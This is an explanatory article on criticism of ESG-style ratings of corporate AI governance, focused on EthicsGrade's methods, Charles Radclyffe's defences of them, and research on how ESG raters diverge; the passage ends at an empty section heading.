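# Criticism of ESG-style ratings of corporate AI governance, and Charles Radclyffe's responses

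## How EthicsGrade rated companies on AI governance

An environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating is a grade that an outside firm gives a company for its conduct in matters such as carbon emissions, labour relations and the running of its board. Investors read these ratings alongside a company's accounts, some relying on them directly and others using them in their own analysis. IR Impact's *Know the score* warned the investor-relations officers who deal with the raters' questionnaires that a company will probably be rated whether or not it cooperates. Raters build a grade from many small judgements. MSCI (2025), one of the largest raters, sorts its material into three pillars, ten themes and 33 key issues, and it scores an issue such as business ethics by combining metrics, including some on how the company oversees ethics.

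Charles Radclyffe and Will Llewelyn founded EthicsGrade, which applied ESG-style ratings to technology. From 2020 it graded companies on how they govern artificial intelligence, data protection, cybersecurity and the environmental impact of their computing. It called these subjects together corporate digital responsibility. Much of the general criticism of ESG ratings applies to firms like EthicsGrade, but nobody seems to have published a critique of EthicsGrade by name.

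### Radclyffe's case for AI as an ESG matter

Radclyffe came to the subject from financial technology. He told TechRound in an interview from late 2021 or early 2022 that in 2011 he was running a data analytics company and worried that some of its work for large financial brands crossed a "creepy line". He later led technology at Deutsche Bank Labs in London, and The Org's directory entry *Charles Radclyffe* lists him as head of AI at the investment firm Fidelity International from October 2018 to February 2020. His job at Fidelity included the firm's own rules for AI. Its investment teams then started asking his opinion of the governance at companies whose shares they held, and he concluded that there was a market for such assessments. He dates the start of EthicsGrade to February 2020, though later company profiles give 2019.

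Radclyffe used an accounting argument for treating AI as an ESG issue. In BRINK News' *AI Is an ESG Issue*, he said that an AI system can equally be an asset or a liability to a company, but that the liability does not appear on the balance sheet. Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets credit. Its accounts show what the system cost and, in time, what it earned, but not whether anyone checked it for unfair refusals, or what a scandal or fine would cost if nobody did. ESG analysis is meant to identify such risks. Radclyffe argued more generally to Grady (2023), in *5 Q's with Charles Radclyffe, CEO of EthicsGrade*, that every company creates risk because every company digitalises, and that investors need to know how mature each company's mitigation is compared with that of others.

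His other reason had more to do with reporting than with risk. He told TechRound that something is an ESG issue if the company reports on it to outsiders, as it does with its carbon targets. He expected the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, to push companies the same way by requiring them to disclose how they manage risk and quality in their AI systems. He hoped that agreed performance measures would follow, so that companies could be compared.

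The accounting argument gives investors a reason to want information about AI governance. It does not show that an outsider can get that information, or that good governance on paper lowers the risk. Radclyffe had already taken a position on the second question before EthicsGrade issued its first grade.

### The design in *Ethical by Design*

In January 2020 Radclyffe and Richard Nodell published a white paper, *Ethical by Design: Measuring and Managing Digital Ethics in the Enterprise*. Its abstract, which the blog post *Explaining ethics?* (2020) reproduced the following month, begins with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. Radclyffe and Nodell argue that technology companies had since begun to talk about ethics, but tended to treat it as a branch of legal compliance or technical safety and used terms such as "ethics board"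 and "ethics council" interchangeably. The two men wanted to treat ethics as a subject of governance in its own right, and to measure the quality of that governance in language that investors and consumers would recognise, so that people could compare organisations without relying on purely subjective judgements.

Their instrument is a matrix of seven criteria, each with a series of ascending levels. For each criterion, a rater finds the highest level whose description the company meets. The matrix has the form of a maturity model, which management consultants have long used to grade how well developed an organisation's procedures are.

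The row for cultural reflection, for example, concerns how closely the people who deliberate on a company's ethical questions match the people its products reach. Radclyffe and Nodell describe a Scottish firm that sells across the United Kingdom but has an entirely Scottish ethics team. Such a firm can reach at most level four out of five. To apply this cap, a rater needs to know only where the firm sells and who is on the team, and doesn't have to judge whether its products are good. The cap would presumably no longer apply if the firm sold only in Scotland or added team members from the rest of its market.

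That is useful in a measure, but it means the row uses geography as a proxy for culture, which a rater cannot observe. An all-Scottish team drawn from one profession and one part of Edinburgh may know little about many of the firm's Scottish customers, and a team with one member from each of the four nations could be just as narrow.

#### Neutrality about values

Radclyffe and Nodell deliberately take no position on what a company should decide. Their example is the gendered chatbot, which presents itself as male or female. Some people object to the practice, especially when the chatbot is presented as a helpful woman, while others see no harm in it. Two firms with opposite policies "could score equally highly", because the matrix grades how each firm arrived at its policy.

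Radclyffe has defended this neutrality several times since, mostly with examples about facial recognition. He told Grady that on an early visit to China he admired how smoothly companies signed up customers by scanning their faces, and that he could imagine how his German colleagues would react to the same proposal. He thought a rater with one set of standards for the whole world would fail, and he said EthicsGrade did not "represent the universal standard of good". He believed it could objectively measure how well a company understood its stakeholders (those with an interest in what it does, such as customers, staff and investors), how far it took their aims into account, and how well it carried out its plans.

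In his BRINK News interview, Radclyffe gave the example of a company that considers facial recognition at the office door, hears its employees' objections, decides against the system and records why. Later it considers the same technology for guarding a factory perimeter, decides that security outweighs privacy there, and again records its reasons. Radclyffe said that five or ten such decisions give engineers a body of case law they can use to work out the next case. He thought a single code of conduct for the whole company was much less useful, and said that companies trying to write one usually stray into ethics washing (displaying ethical principles to win trust without changing their conduct). On this account, a rater should look for reasoned decisions and give little credit for a list of principles.

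The neutrality has limits, however, because rewarding consultation and representation presupposes that the people affected by a technology should have a say in it. A company that prefers to leave such questions to its engineers, or to the law, will score badly however well its products turn out. EthicsGrade's later ratings went further. In sample company summaries released in 2023, which appear in FF News' *EthicsGrade Employs GenAI to Revolutionise ESG Ratings for Corporate AI Systems*, it marked companies down where researchers found no consultation with unions over automation plans, no enforcement of a statement on equity and inclusion, or no effort to cut the energy that technology consumes. Many people would applaud these practices, but the criteria still reflect views about what a good company does, and a firm that opposed them after careful deliberation could not have scored as highly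 as one that agreed. EthicsGrade could reply that its customers were free to weight the criteria by their own values, which moves the choice from the rater to the user.

#### The prediction

The white paper also predicts that a firm at the top level is unlikely to build anything that a group of its stakeholders would find abhorrent. Events could confirm or refute this prediction. Investors have good reason to care about it, because without it a high grade describes a company's committees but doesn't indicate what the company will do.

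Radclyffe and Nodell's prediction is hard to reconcile with the chatbot example. If some customers detest gendered assistants and others are offended by their removal, a company that serves both will upset somebody whichever policy it adopts, even if it followed an exemplary procedure. Radclyffe's later remarks suggest that the company should find the points of tension between its stakeholders and explain its decision. People who have heard the reasons for a decision may find it easier to live with, though this is a weaker result than the one he and Nodell predicted.

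Testing the prediction would require following many companies for years and comparing how often high and low scorers built things their stakeholders abhorred. A single scandal at a well-graded company wouldn't be enough, because "unlikely" allows for exceptions. There would also be few high scorers to compare. TechRound reported that in one set of quarterly ratings from 2022, only 89 of 302 companies got a C or better and only a handful got an A.

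### From public data to a letter grade

The working system was much larger than the seven-row matrix, but it kept some of the matrix's ideas. In early 2022, Tech Monitor listed stakeholder engagement and the place of ethics in system design among the system's measures. The 2023 summaries also fault companies for not separating digital ethics from regulatory compliance in what they publish, so the white paper's opening complaint had become a scoring item. Other items cover whether the company has a chief digital officer, an AI ethics board with a clear membership and terms of reference, a simple way to raise a concern with that board, and any body that can veto a project on ethical grounds.

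According to A-Team Insight's *EthicsGrade Measures the ESG Risks of ESG Technology*, the firm first used software to scrape ESG data that companies had made public and select what was relevant to digital responsibility. By 2023, EthicsGrade claimed to have more than 1,000 data points for each company it graded.

EthicsGrade next had to judge which risks were material to a particular company, meaning important enough to affect the company or the people who deal with it. Anyone could read its company reports for free if they answered a short questionnaire about their relationship with the company, and the answers helped EthicsGrade make this judgment. Some of the questions were odd, such as whether the reader cared more about bees or dolphins. However, people who look up a company's ethics rating are a self-selected group, and they may have different concerns from employees or customers who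 don't look it up.

EthicsGrade then sent the company about 20 questions on the points that looked most material and invited it to add non-public information. TechRound's *15. EthicsGrade*, a profile in the firm's own words, describes a longer version, in which a survey platform called InsideView chose the 60 most relevant of its 300 questions and filled in predicted answers for the company to correct or confirm. EthicsGrade calculated the scores only after this stage. The data it passed to clients included no underlying evidence that wasn't already public, so a private answer could apparently change a score without the client seeing that answer.

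EthicsGrade's ratings consisted of a score out of 100 and a letter grade. In published examples, a score of 80 received an A, 65.49 a C, and both 59.22 and 56.52 a D, which would fit bands ten points wide. Two other marks, R and NR, were outside this scale. In the 2022 ratings, EthicsGrade gave an R to 90 companies because its research had not given it enough confidence to grade their governance. It explained that such a company might be young, have barely started to use AI, or govern it in an unsophisticated way. The R did not distinguish between these cases, though the difference would matter to an investor. One company with a score of 32.03 received an NR, evidently a lower mark than R.

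### Coverage, and how much of it was research

In the TechRound interview of late 2021 or early 2022, Radclyffe said EthicsGrade covered more than 280 companies. At about the same time, Tech Monitor put the number at more than 200, some of them separately scored divisions of a larger company. The quarterly ratings later in 2022 covered 302. An undated A-Team Insight article gives a figure of around 3,000, and the 2023 announcement put EthicsGrade's "universe" at 3,600.

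EthicsGrade was a small firm and probably did not increase its research tenfold in a year or so. The same announcement describes a new platform, live from 27 April 2023, that used OpenAI's GPT language model to extract information from corporate websites and long documents, supplementing the work of EthicsGrade's analysts. It used GPT for approximately 300 companies, close to the number the firm had been grading all along, and EthicsGrade planned to extend this to the other 3,300 by the end of the year. The firm already had its own statistical model, and Tess Buckley, an analyst there, said in The Fintech Times' *Demystifying ESG Reporting* that the platform used predictive modelling to determine companies' scores. The scores for most of the 3,600 companies were therefore probably a model's estimates of what research would have found. Radclyffe acknowledged the irony of using AI to rate companies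 on AI, and said that people kept a significant role in the method.

### What became of the ratings

The questions to companies turned out to be the weak point. Radclyffe told A-Team Insight that choosing them carefully brought "a very good response rate", but TechRound's later profile of the firm describes it as "struggling to gain traction" in its efforts to obtain non-public data. Both accounts may be true if companies would answer 20 questions on technology but balked when EthicsGrade tried to widen its data to the rest of ESG. The firm acted on the second account. Its staff asked sustainability officers how to design a better survey, and according to TechRound's *41. EthicsAnswer*, the officers replied that they were overwhelmed by surveys and needed help filling them in.

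EthicsGrade already had software that could predict the answers to its own questionnaire, so it turned that software into a product for companies, first called MagicAnswer and later EthicsAnswer. A company uploads a survey from an investor or rating agency, and the software drafts replies from published reports and the company's own documents, with the supporting passages attached. TechRound's *28. EthicsAnswer* calls the change a "pivot" and describes EthicsGrade as a research platform "originally focused" on digital responsibility. A-Team Insight's *EthicsAnswer Creates ESG-Trained AI to Ease Disclosure Pain* places the business in Wales. The Org's directory entry *Charles Radclyffe* lists him as running EA, an autofill service for corporate documents, with EthicsGrade among his earlier posts, but the site's other entry for him still lists him as head of EthicsGrade. None of these accounts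 gives a date for the last ratings. Most likely, EthicsGrade stopped actively rating companies at some point after 2023 and its technology is now used in a product for the companies it used to rate.

EthicsGrade was more open than most raters while it operated. It made its headline grades public in 2020, and Buckley said in 2023 that all its grades and research were on its website, with a scorecard for each company. The white paper had set out the original seven criteria, but the firm seems never to have published a full account of the later method, with all 300 survey questions, the weight of each answer and how the predictive model worked. A reader could see that a company had lost marks for having no ethics board, but nobody outside the firm could have recalculated the grade.

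## Policies and disclosures as evidence of conduct

A company that loses marks for having no AI ethics board can regain them by setting one up and publishing its terms of reference, without changing any of its products. Most of EthicsGrade's published criteria are process measures, which record whether a policy, body or procedure exists. An outcome measure records what happened, such as a fine, a harm to customers or a system's measured error rate.

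Critics of ESG ratings object to relying on process measures because most of the evidence for them comes from the company itself. Reporting costs less than delaying or cancelling a product, so a badly run company can do it too, while a well-run one may not bother. A company can therefore score high because of good publicity or low because it disclosed little.

The strength of this argument depends on what the company reports. A disclosure is good evidence when a badly run company would find it hard to make. If a phone maker describes in detail which data its phones collect and where they send them, security researchers can check the description against the phone. A statement that a company values fairness is consistent with almost anything the company might do.

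### Ethics washing

Academics call the worst version of this ethics washing. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in their systematic review *Digital ethicswashing*, describe it as using misleading communication to create an impression of ethical AI when no substantive ethical theory, argument or application is in place. They compare it to greenwashing and say that it became prominent in 2019, when Thomas Metzinger applied the term to the European Union's AI guidelines, which he had helped write as a member of an expert panel. The review also covers "ethics bashing", in which critics come to dismiss AI ethics altogether.

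Other researchers place the problem inside the company. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint, while product roadmaps, release cycles and partnerships shape the real decisions. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), on the ethical decisions of product managers, says that easy, low-risk activities such as writing high-level principles lend themselves to ethics washing. It argues that the fault lies in failing to turn principles into regular practice, not in having them. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) makes the same point about governance structures, which can exist formally but have little practical influence.

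If ethics washing is a gap between policy and practice, a rater who looks only at the policy can't detect it. Two companies with identical ethics boards on paper would get the same mark even if one consulted its board before every launch and the other never convened it. On some items, EthicsGrade also asked whether anyone monitored a company's statement of values and whether any body could veto a project on ethical grounds. A veto is better evidence than a statement because managers give up some control when they grant it, but an outsider can't easily tell whether anyone has ever dared to use it.

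### What moved EthicsGrade's scores

In the ratings that Tech Monitor reported in early 2022, four Microsoft divisions (cloud, hardware, Teams and Skype) each scored 80, and no other company got an A. A cloud business and a video-calling service are unlikely to govern AI exactly equally well. The four scores were probably based on the same company-wide policies, and if so, they provide little information about any one product.

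EthicsGrade gave cloud providers an average score of 65.50, makers of human-resources software 50.1, and the fintech company Revolut 39. Cloud providers sell to large companies that press them to handle data responsibly. The ranking would look the same whether this pressure improved their governance or only produced more documents for EthicsGrade to read.

Dating apps ranked last by a wide margin, which Radclyffe attributed to the industry's "pushback" against outside assessment of its AI policies. An investor might reasonably hold that resistance against a company, but would learn little from it about how an app treats its users' data or decides which people to show them.

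Changes in a score are easier to interpret, because one can ask what changed at the company. TechRound's *EthicsGrade reveals latest digital governance ratings for global companies* gives EthicsGrade's reasons for several changes in 2022:

- British Airways fell from R, the mark for companies that EthicsGrade could not grade with confidence, to NR, because a link to its information on workers' rights and union membership had expired.
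- Alibaba Cloud fell from D to R after it removed material on responsible automation and the retraining of former employees. Details on improving representation in its AI development team were also missing.
- Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, climbed from D to B. Security researchers had found in 2020 and 2021 that it tracked users without explicit consent, even when they browsed anonymously. In April 2022 it published white papers on its security and privacy.

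British Airways could have lost its mark without changing how it treated any worker. Alibaba's case is more ambiguous, since a company might withdraw a description of a retraining programme because it has ended the programme. Xiaomi's white papers were more convincing because the kind of people who had caught the company before could check them. The papers may describe real improvements, but EthicsGrade raised the grade soon after they came out, when it was early to know whether the company had changed its behaviour. Radclyffe called the response reassuring but said it remained to be seen whether Xiaomi could avoid making the news for the wrong reasons, a sensible reservation that the B grade did not convey.

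He was less cautious about silence, saying that customers and investors should see red flags at unrated online companies, particularly those whose business models rely on AI, and that companies with an R tended to be "defensive" about challenges to their governance. This view is reasonable if a well-governed company can show its governance with little effort and a badly governed one can't fake it, because the silent companies will then mostly be those with nothing good to show. But many of these disclosures are easy to fake, so silence may only mean that a company doesn't care about ratings, and the companies that do publish will include both good and bad.

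### "Not found" and absent

*EthicsGrade utilises ChatGPT to firm up ESG ratings*, an unedited press release on Finextra, includes EthicsGrade's sample summaries from 2023 for four companies. Apple scored 65.49 (a C), Wells Fargo 59.22 (a D), HSBC 56.52 (a D) and TikTok 32.03 (an NR). The wording is mostly careful. Apple "was not found to have" an AI ethics board with clear membership, and EthicsGrade "found no evidence" that any body there could veto a project. Phrases like these, which appear throughout all four summaries, describe the result of a search. But the summaries then present each failed search as a weakness of the company, and the scores presumably reflect that.

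How safely a rater can conclude from "not found" that a company has no ethics board depends on how much companies publish. Suppose that half of 100 large companies have a board, and that they publish enough for a researcher to find nine boards out of ten. The researcher finds 45 boards and records "not found" for 55 companies, of which only five (9%) have one. If the companies are secretive and the researcher finds only three boards in ten, "not found" covers 85 companies, and 35 of them (41%) have a board. "Not found" is therefore much weaker evidence of absence when companies are secretive, and a rater who ignores this difference will be hardest on companies that keep their arrangements private.

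Some absences also seem to count more than once. The summary for Apple reports that the company has no ethics board and then that it doesn't explain how to raise an issue with the ethics board. TikTok's missing committee appears again as a lack of transparency about how AI ethics committees are funded. Meanwhile, both banks got a favourable mention for acknowledging Pride month, a disclosure that takes almost no effort.

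EthicsGrade used GPT both to search companies' documents and to write the summaries. A "not found" result could therefore also be wrong because the model had overlooked a published passage. The model could also add material that nobody had researched. For example, the Apple summary opens by praising the company's product design and loyal customers, which has nothing to do with governance and probably came from the model's general knowledge.

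Radclyffe promised "a significant human-in-the-loop component" and a content moderation policy that he hoped other companies would copy. The announcement gave no details of either, which matters because of the size of the task. With 1,000 data points for each of the 3,600 companies it planned to cover, EthicsGrade would have had 3.6 million to check. At a minute each, checking them once would take 60,000 hours, or roughly 33 years of work for one person, so EthicsGrade could only have checked a sample.

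It is also much harder for a reviewer to catch a committee the model missed than one it invented. The reviewer can ask for the document behind an invented committee and see that there isn't one, but has to repeat the search to find a missed committee. A better model would miss fewer documents, but it still couldn't find what a company had never published.

### Do ESG scores follow disclosure or conduct?

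Nobody seems to have tested whether EthicsGrade's grades matched how companies behaved. Researchers have run such tests on larger ESG raters, which also rely heavily on what companies report.

In *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) compared 147 American mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds with 2,428 other funds run by the same managers in the same years, from 2010 to 2018. They matched the funds' shareholdings to a database of penalties from more than 50 federal agencies, then calculated the share of each fund's money invested in companies that had broken the law that year.

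The average figure across all funds was about 0.5. After adjusting for factors including fund size, returns and the industries invested in, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that ESG funds had 2.6 percentage points more of their money in violators. The gap was 3.8 points for labour violations, and company size could explain part of it, since big companies have more workplaces to inspect. For consumer protection violations, ESG funds were 2.3 points lower, perhaps because those cases get more press coverage and appear more often in company filings. Despite having more money in violators overall, the ESG funds held companies with higher ESG scores.

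To explain this, Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined what moved the scores. They compared each company's scores across years in two widely used sets of ratings, from MSCI and Thomson Reuters, with more than 8,500 company-years for each. Both scores rose with the amount of ESG information a company published, though the link was weaker for MSCI. Both were also higher in years when the company disclosed its direct carbon emissions, by nearly four points for Thomson Reuters. Lower emissions relative to sales did not raise the scores, and fines for breaking federal law had no detectable effect on either.

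Raters might defend ignoring some of those fines because the median labour penalty was under $20,000. Rewarding a company for disclosing its emissions, however high they are, would be harder to defend. These examples don't concern AI, and EthicsGrade's method may have been better. But EthicsGrade used the same kind of evidence, and what happened to Xiaomi and British Airways in 2022 fits the same pattern.

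ESG ratings commonly depend on company reports. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* classified more than 2,000 metrics from eight major rating products. According to the asset manager Mirova, 68% of the metrics capture self-reported policies and activities and only 30% measure outcomes. Electronics Watch's *The limitations of ESG data* (2025) puts the self-reported share above 80% for labour and human rights, with no input from workers in the supply chain.

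Disclosure about AI is becoming routine. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, reports that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed something about AI in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Their conduct probably didn't improve as quickly. She also describes a large gap between the ethical principles in companies' AI strategies and what they carry out, drawing on the project behind the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). When most companies publish a policy, having one no longer sets a company apart, so a rater needs to know how the company applies it.

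### The difficulty of measuring outcomes

The obvious remedy is to score results. S&P Global's *How an engaged, transparent approach provides a higher quality view* (2026), which is partly an advertisement for the firm's own scores, acknowledges that critics accuse many raters of rewarding "tick-box" disclosure. It says that 60% of the questions in the firm's assessment collect quantitative indicators, such as lost-time injury rates, and that 77% of those also award points for improvement and for comparison with peers. That comes to 46% of all questions. S&P Global scores new questions on disclosure alone at first, then moves towards scoring performance as reporting matures.

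EthicsGrade could have made the same defence, since AI governance was a new subject with few agreed indicators. A-Team Insight described EthicsGrade's social justice measure as focusing on the real-world outcomes of algorithms, and gave Radclyffe's example of the algorithm that set British pupils' exam grades during the pandemic. But the four summaries from 2023 cover boards, officers, statements and procedures, and none includes a tested error rate or a count of people harmed.

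Part of the reason is that AI has no settled equivalent of an injury rate. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 34 papers on how to evaluate trustworthy AI and found that the most common approaches were conceptual and lacked practical detail or testing. There were several automated tests for fairness, but someone still had to decide what was fair in each use.

Technical measures can also mislead. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, examined AI governance tools published mainly by governments and international bodies. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that scholars had found problematic when used unsuitably on AI systems. A flawed fairness test might give an investor more false confidence than a policy document, because it produces a number.

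Counting scandals can also mislead. Sustainable Investor's *ESG Metrics Not Sufficient* quotes an OECD warning that a company with few controversies may be well managed or may simply have escaped public attention. Some newer raters measure what they can observe from outside. In July 2026, GARP, an association of risk professionals, described one such product from the security firm ImmuniWeb, which assesses a company's AI readiness alongside its website security, encryption and exposure on the dark web. A company can't improve those security figures by publishing a policy, but they have little bearing on whether its lending algorithm treats applicants fairly.

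Process measures still have some value, especially where harms are rare or slow to appear. A rater can notice, before a risky system hurts anyone, that nobody is responsible for it. The value of these measures depends on whether the company actually follows the process.

### Radclyffe's answers

Radclyffe also worried about ethics washing. He told BRINK News that companies fall into a trap when they write one set of principles for everyone, because the engineers then "don't quite get it right" and the failure makes embarrassing headlines. His alternative, the file of five or ten reasoned decisions, is a good answer in principle. It records the project, objection and result for each decision, and an outsider can sometimes confirm the result, for instance by checking that the office door still takes swipe cards.

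A company can still choose which cases to show, and five flattering decisions out of 200 would look like a thoughtful record. To prevent this, a rater would need a list of all the company's AI projects and the right to choose which ones to examine, which is more access than EthicsGrade had. There is also little sign that its published scores drew on individual decisions. The nearest example is Google Cloud, which according to Tech Monitor did well partly because it put its principles into practice through "deep ethical analyses". The 2023 summaries don't mention any individual decisions.

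Radclyffe also proposed judging companies by their own standards. He told TechRound that EthicsGrade would publish its ratings alongside each company's stated values, so that users could see whether the company lived up to them. In 2023 he told Grady that the role of a ratings organisation was to show how well companies perform against what they say is important. Of all his answers, this one comes closest to addressing ethics washing as defined, because it aims to measure the gap between what companies say and what they do.

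Rating a company against its own stated values still requires independent evidence of what the company did, because its account of how it honours those values is no more reliable than its account of its ethics board. This approach also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a commitment to "innovation" is much harder to break than a commitment to test every product for bias. A rater could guard against this by requiring every company to take a position on a minimum list of subjects, though some of the standards would then be the rater's own.

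Grady also asked Radclyffe whether rating AI ethics this way would attract the same criticism as greenwashing. Radclyffe replied that EthicsGrade wanted to hold up a mirror to people and ask what they cared about. He said it did not aim to judge their answers, because ESG issues involve trade-offs with no right answer.

This answers a different objection. A personalised score is a weighted sum of EthicsGrade's marks for privacy, energy use and so on. Letting users set the weights doesn't correct marks that greenwashing has distorted. If a company has earned its privacy mark with a misleading white paper, the user who cares most about privacy will get the most misleading score. His claim that a rater can objectively measure how well a company carries out its plans is more relevant, but he didn't explain how EthicsGrade would verify this.

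Radclyffe addresses the evidence problem most fully in an academic paper, *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023). It reviews ALTAI, an online questionnaire that the European Commission's expert group on AI released in 2020. A company answers questions such as whether it can safely stop a system or whether it has considered an ethics review board. The tool then charts the company's scores on seven principles and lists improvements. Radclyffe and his co-authors liked the move from principles to procedures, but objected that under the norms of audit "one does not mark one's own homework". They wanted a system of independent auditors and rating schemes, and noted that independent audit is already common in financial reporting.

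EthicsGrade only partly met this objection. An outsider did the grading, but much of the evidence still came from the company's own published policies and questionnaire answers. A financial auditor, by contrast, can ask for invoices and count the stock. The frameworks that McCormack and Bendechache reviewed likewise call for outside accreditors with some access to the AI system itself. The ALTAI review also criticized the fact that users couldn't see how much each question contributed to the result, which was true of EthicsGrade too.

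In their review, Radclyffe and colleagues argue that ALTAI can reduce a company's risk whatever its score. If something goes wrong, a company with a low score can say that it knew about the weakness and was working on it, while one with a high score can say "we did everything reasonably expected of us". They say the second defence depends on regular updates to the tool, and that an independent audit would build more trust. Without an audit, though, a company could use such a defence after only filling in a form, which would worry anyone concerned about ethics washing.

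They also thought that companies needed to know how they compared with their peers. ALTAI uses one standard for everyone, so a start-up may get a low score that is appropriate to its size and then decline to publish it. Comparison with similar companies would remove that deterrent. They cited credit ratings, academic grades and car safety schemes as models, but each of those also uses evidence that the subject can't simply write for itself. Safety assessors crash the car, examiners set the paper, and lenders can see whether a borrower has repaid. A league table of AI governance that relies on what companies choose to publish may only show which of them is best at publishing.

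## Why raters disagree, and who pays them

An investor who compares ESG ratings from different raters will often find that they disagree. A company near the top of one rater's list can be below average on another's. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, nearly always match from one rater to the next.

### Scope, measurement and weights

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, measured this disagreement and traced its causes. They obtained ratings from six large raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI), along with the 709 indicators behind them, and compared the ratings of the 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014. A correlation of 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71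 and averaged 0.54. Berg and colleagues give a figure of 0.99 for credit ratings.

Raters agreed least on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for environmental and 0.42 for social matters. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to rate AI governance, although the study's governance indicators mostly concerned things such as boards, audits and executive pay.

Raters may disagree for three reasons, which Berg and colleagues call scope, measurement and weight divergence. Scope divergence means that raters cover different subjects, as when only one of them looks at lobbying. Measurement divergence means that they measure the same subject differently, as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Weight divergence means that they give the subjects different weights, so their overall ratings can differ even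 if they give a company identical marks on every subject.

To separate the three sources of disagreement, they sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as product safety and water, and averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a mark. They then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced each rater's published scores. For each pair of raters, they recalculated both ratings using only the shared categories and a single set of weights. Any remaining difference had to come from the marks, so they counted it as measurement. They counted differences from categories that only one rater covered as scope, and attributed the rest to weight.

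On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The exact split depends on the method. When Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators by a different taxonomy, measurement's share rose to 60%. Under another statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight still played only a minor role.

Some measurement disagreements are hard to excuse. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the raters' scores for this had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, companies that scored well with Sustainalytics tended to score badly with Moody's.

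Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a rater who gave a company a high mark in one category tended to give it high marks in others. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in marks, after allowing for the company and the category. It arises possibly because analysts specialise in companies rather than subjects and form a general opinion of each company. In AI governance, a company's publishing habits could have a similar effect, since a company that publishes little will lose marks on many criteria.

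### Why more disclosure may not help

Radclyffe hoped that the EU's AI Act would make companies disclose more, and that agreed performance measures would follow. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi give reason to doubt that more disclosure will lead to agreement. They compared ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics for companies in 69 countries between 2004 and 2016, and found that the raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. When a country or stock exchange made ESG disclosure compulsory, companies there published more, and the raters' disagreement about them grew.

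They explain this by saying that raters have to interpret each new figure. Suppose a bank discloses that its lending algorithm approves 62% of men and 58% of women. One rater might mark the bank down for the gap, while another might give it credit for testing and publishing the result. A third might want to know whether the applicants had similar incomes. If the bank had published nothing, all three would probably have recorded the same lack of disclosure.

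Christensen and colleagues also found that raters disagree less about inputs, such as whether a company has a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as the percentage of women it employs. This is a problem for anyone who wants raters to move from inputs to outcomes, because raters who do so may agree even less at first. Christensen and colleagues worry that the lack of consensus will encourage raters to stay with inputs.

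Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects divergence to persist because ESG ratings lack a single measurable outcome. Lenders eventually learn whether a borrower defaulted, but no comparable event shows whether a company was responsible. *The Market for ESG Ratings*, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of a 2026 journal article, adds that an ESG rater has to choose between specialising in a few subjects and spreading its effort over many. EthicsGrade specialised. A survey by the consultancy ERM found that investors trust ESG data much less than before but still treat ESG ratings as key to their decisions, according to BusinessGreen's *Study points to 'sharp drop' in investor confidence in ESG data quality* (2026).

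### Radclyffe's personalised ratings

Radclyffe accepts that ESG raters, unlike credit raters, disagree. He told TechRound that EthicsGrade wanted to find out what each client valued and show that client "the investment universe through that lens", although the intuitive response would be to standardise ESG. He joked to Grady that the firm would have succeeded on the day it had as clients both the *New York Times*, which has a largely liberal readership, and the *New York Post*, which has a more conservative one. "The same engine" would produce an ESG index for each.

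A small invented example shows what this can achieve. A rater gives two companies marks out of 100 on three criteria:

| | Privacy | Consulting workers | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Company B | 50 | 80 | 60 |

A privacy campaigner puts 60% of the weight on privacy and 20% on each of the other two criteria. Company A then scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 68, and B scores 58. A trade union's pension fund puts 60% on consulting workers and 20% on each of the others, which gives A 52 and B 70. The ranking reverses even though both use the same marks for each criterion.

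The energy marks are equal, so A's lead over B is 30 times the weight on privacy minus 40 times the weight on consultation. A comes first for anyone whose weight on privacy is more than 4/3 times their weight on consultation. Radclyffe is right that a single standard would be no improvement here, because it would impose one user's priorities on the other.

Suppose a second rater studies the same companies and gives A 40 for privacy instead of 80. The campaigner's score for A falls from 68 to 44, below B's 58. Her values haven't changed, but the two raters now give her opposite advice. She can't fix this by adjusting her weights, so someone has to find out which privacy mark is right. On the second rater's marks, B equals or beats A on every criterion, so B will never rank below A whatever weights she chooses. The two raters' scores for A differ by 40 times the weight on privacy, so they agree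 only if she gives no weight to privacy, the criterion she cares about most.

By Berg and colleagues' estimate, personalisation directly addresses the 6% of divergence that comes from weights. It can also address part of the 38% that comes from scope, since users can drop a criterion by giving it a weight of zero. But they can't add a criterion that the rater never measured, and EthicsGrade measured only digital responsibility. Personalisation would not reduce the 56% that comes from measurement, even if the rater covered everything.

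The 6% figure may understate how much weights matter to the users Radclyffe had in mind. It comes from a comparison of six firms that sell to broadly similar investors, and readers of the *Times* and the *Post* probably differ more than those firms do. But weights change a ranking only if companies do well on some criteria and badly on others. If EthicsGrade's marks mostly reflected how much a company published, some companies would have scored well on nearly everything, and clients with very different values would have received much the same ranking.

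Users may also disagree about whether a practice is good at all. A *Post* reader who thinks unions hold companies back could give no weight to EthicsGrade's criterion on consulting them about automation, but would need a negative weight to mark a company down for consulting them.

### Who pays for a rating

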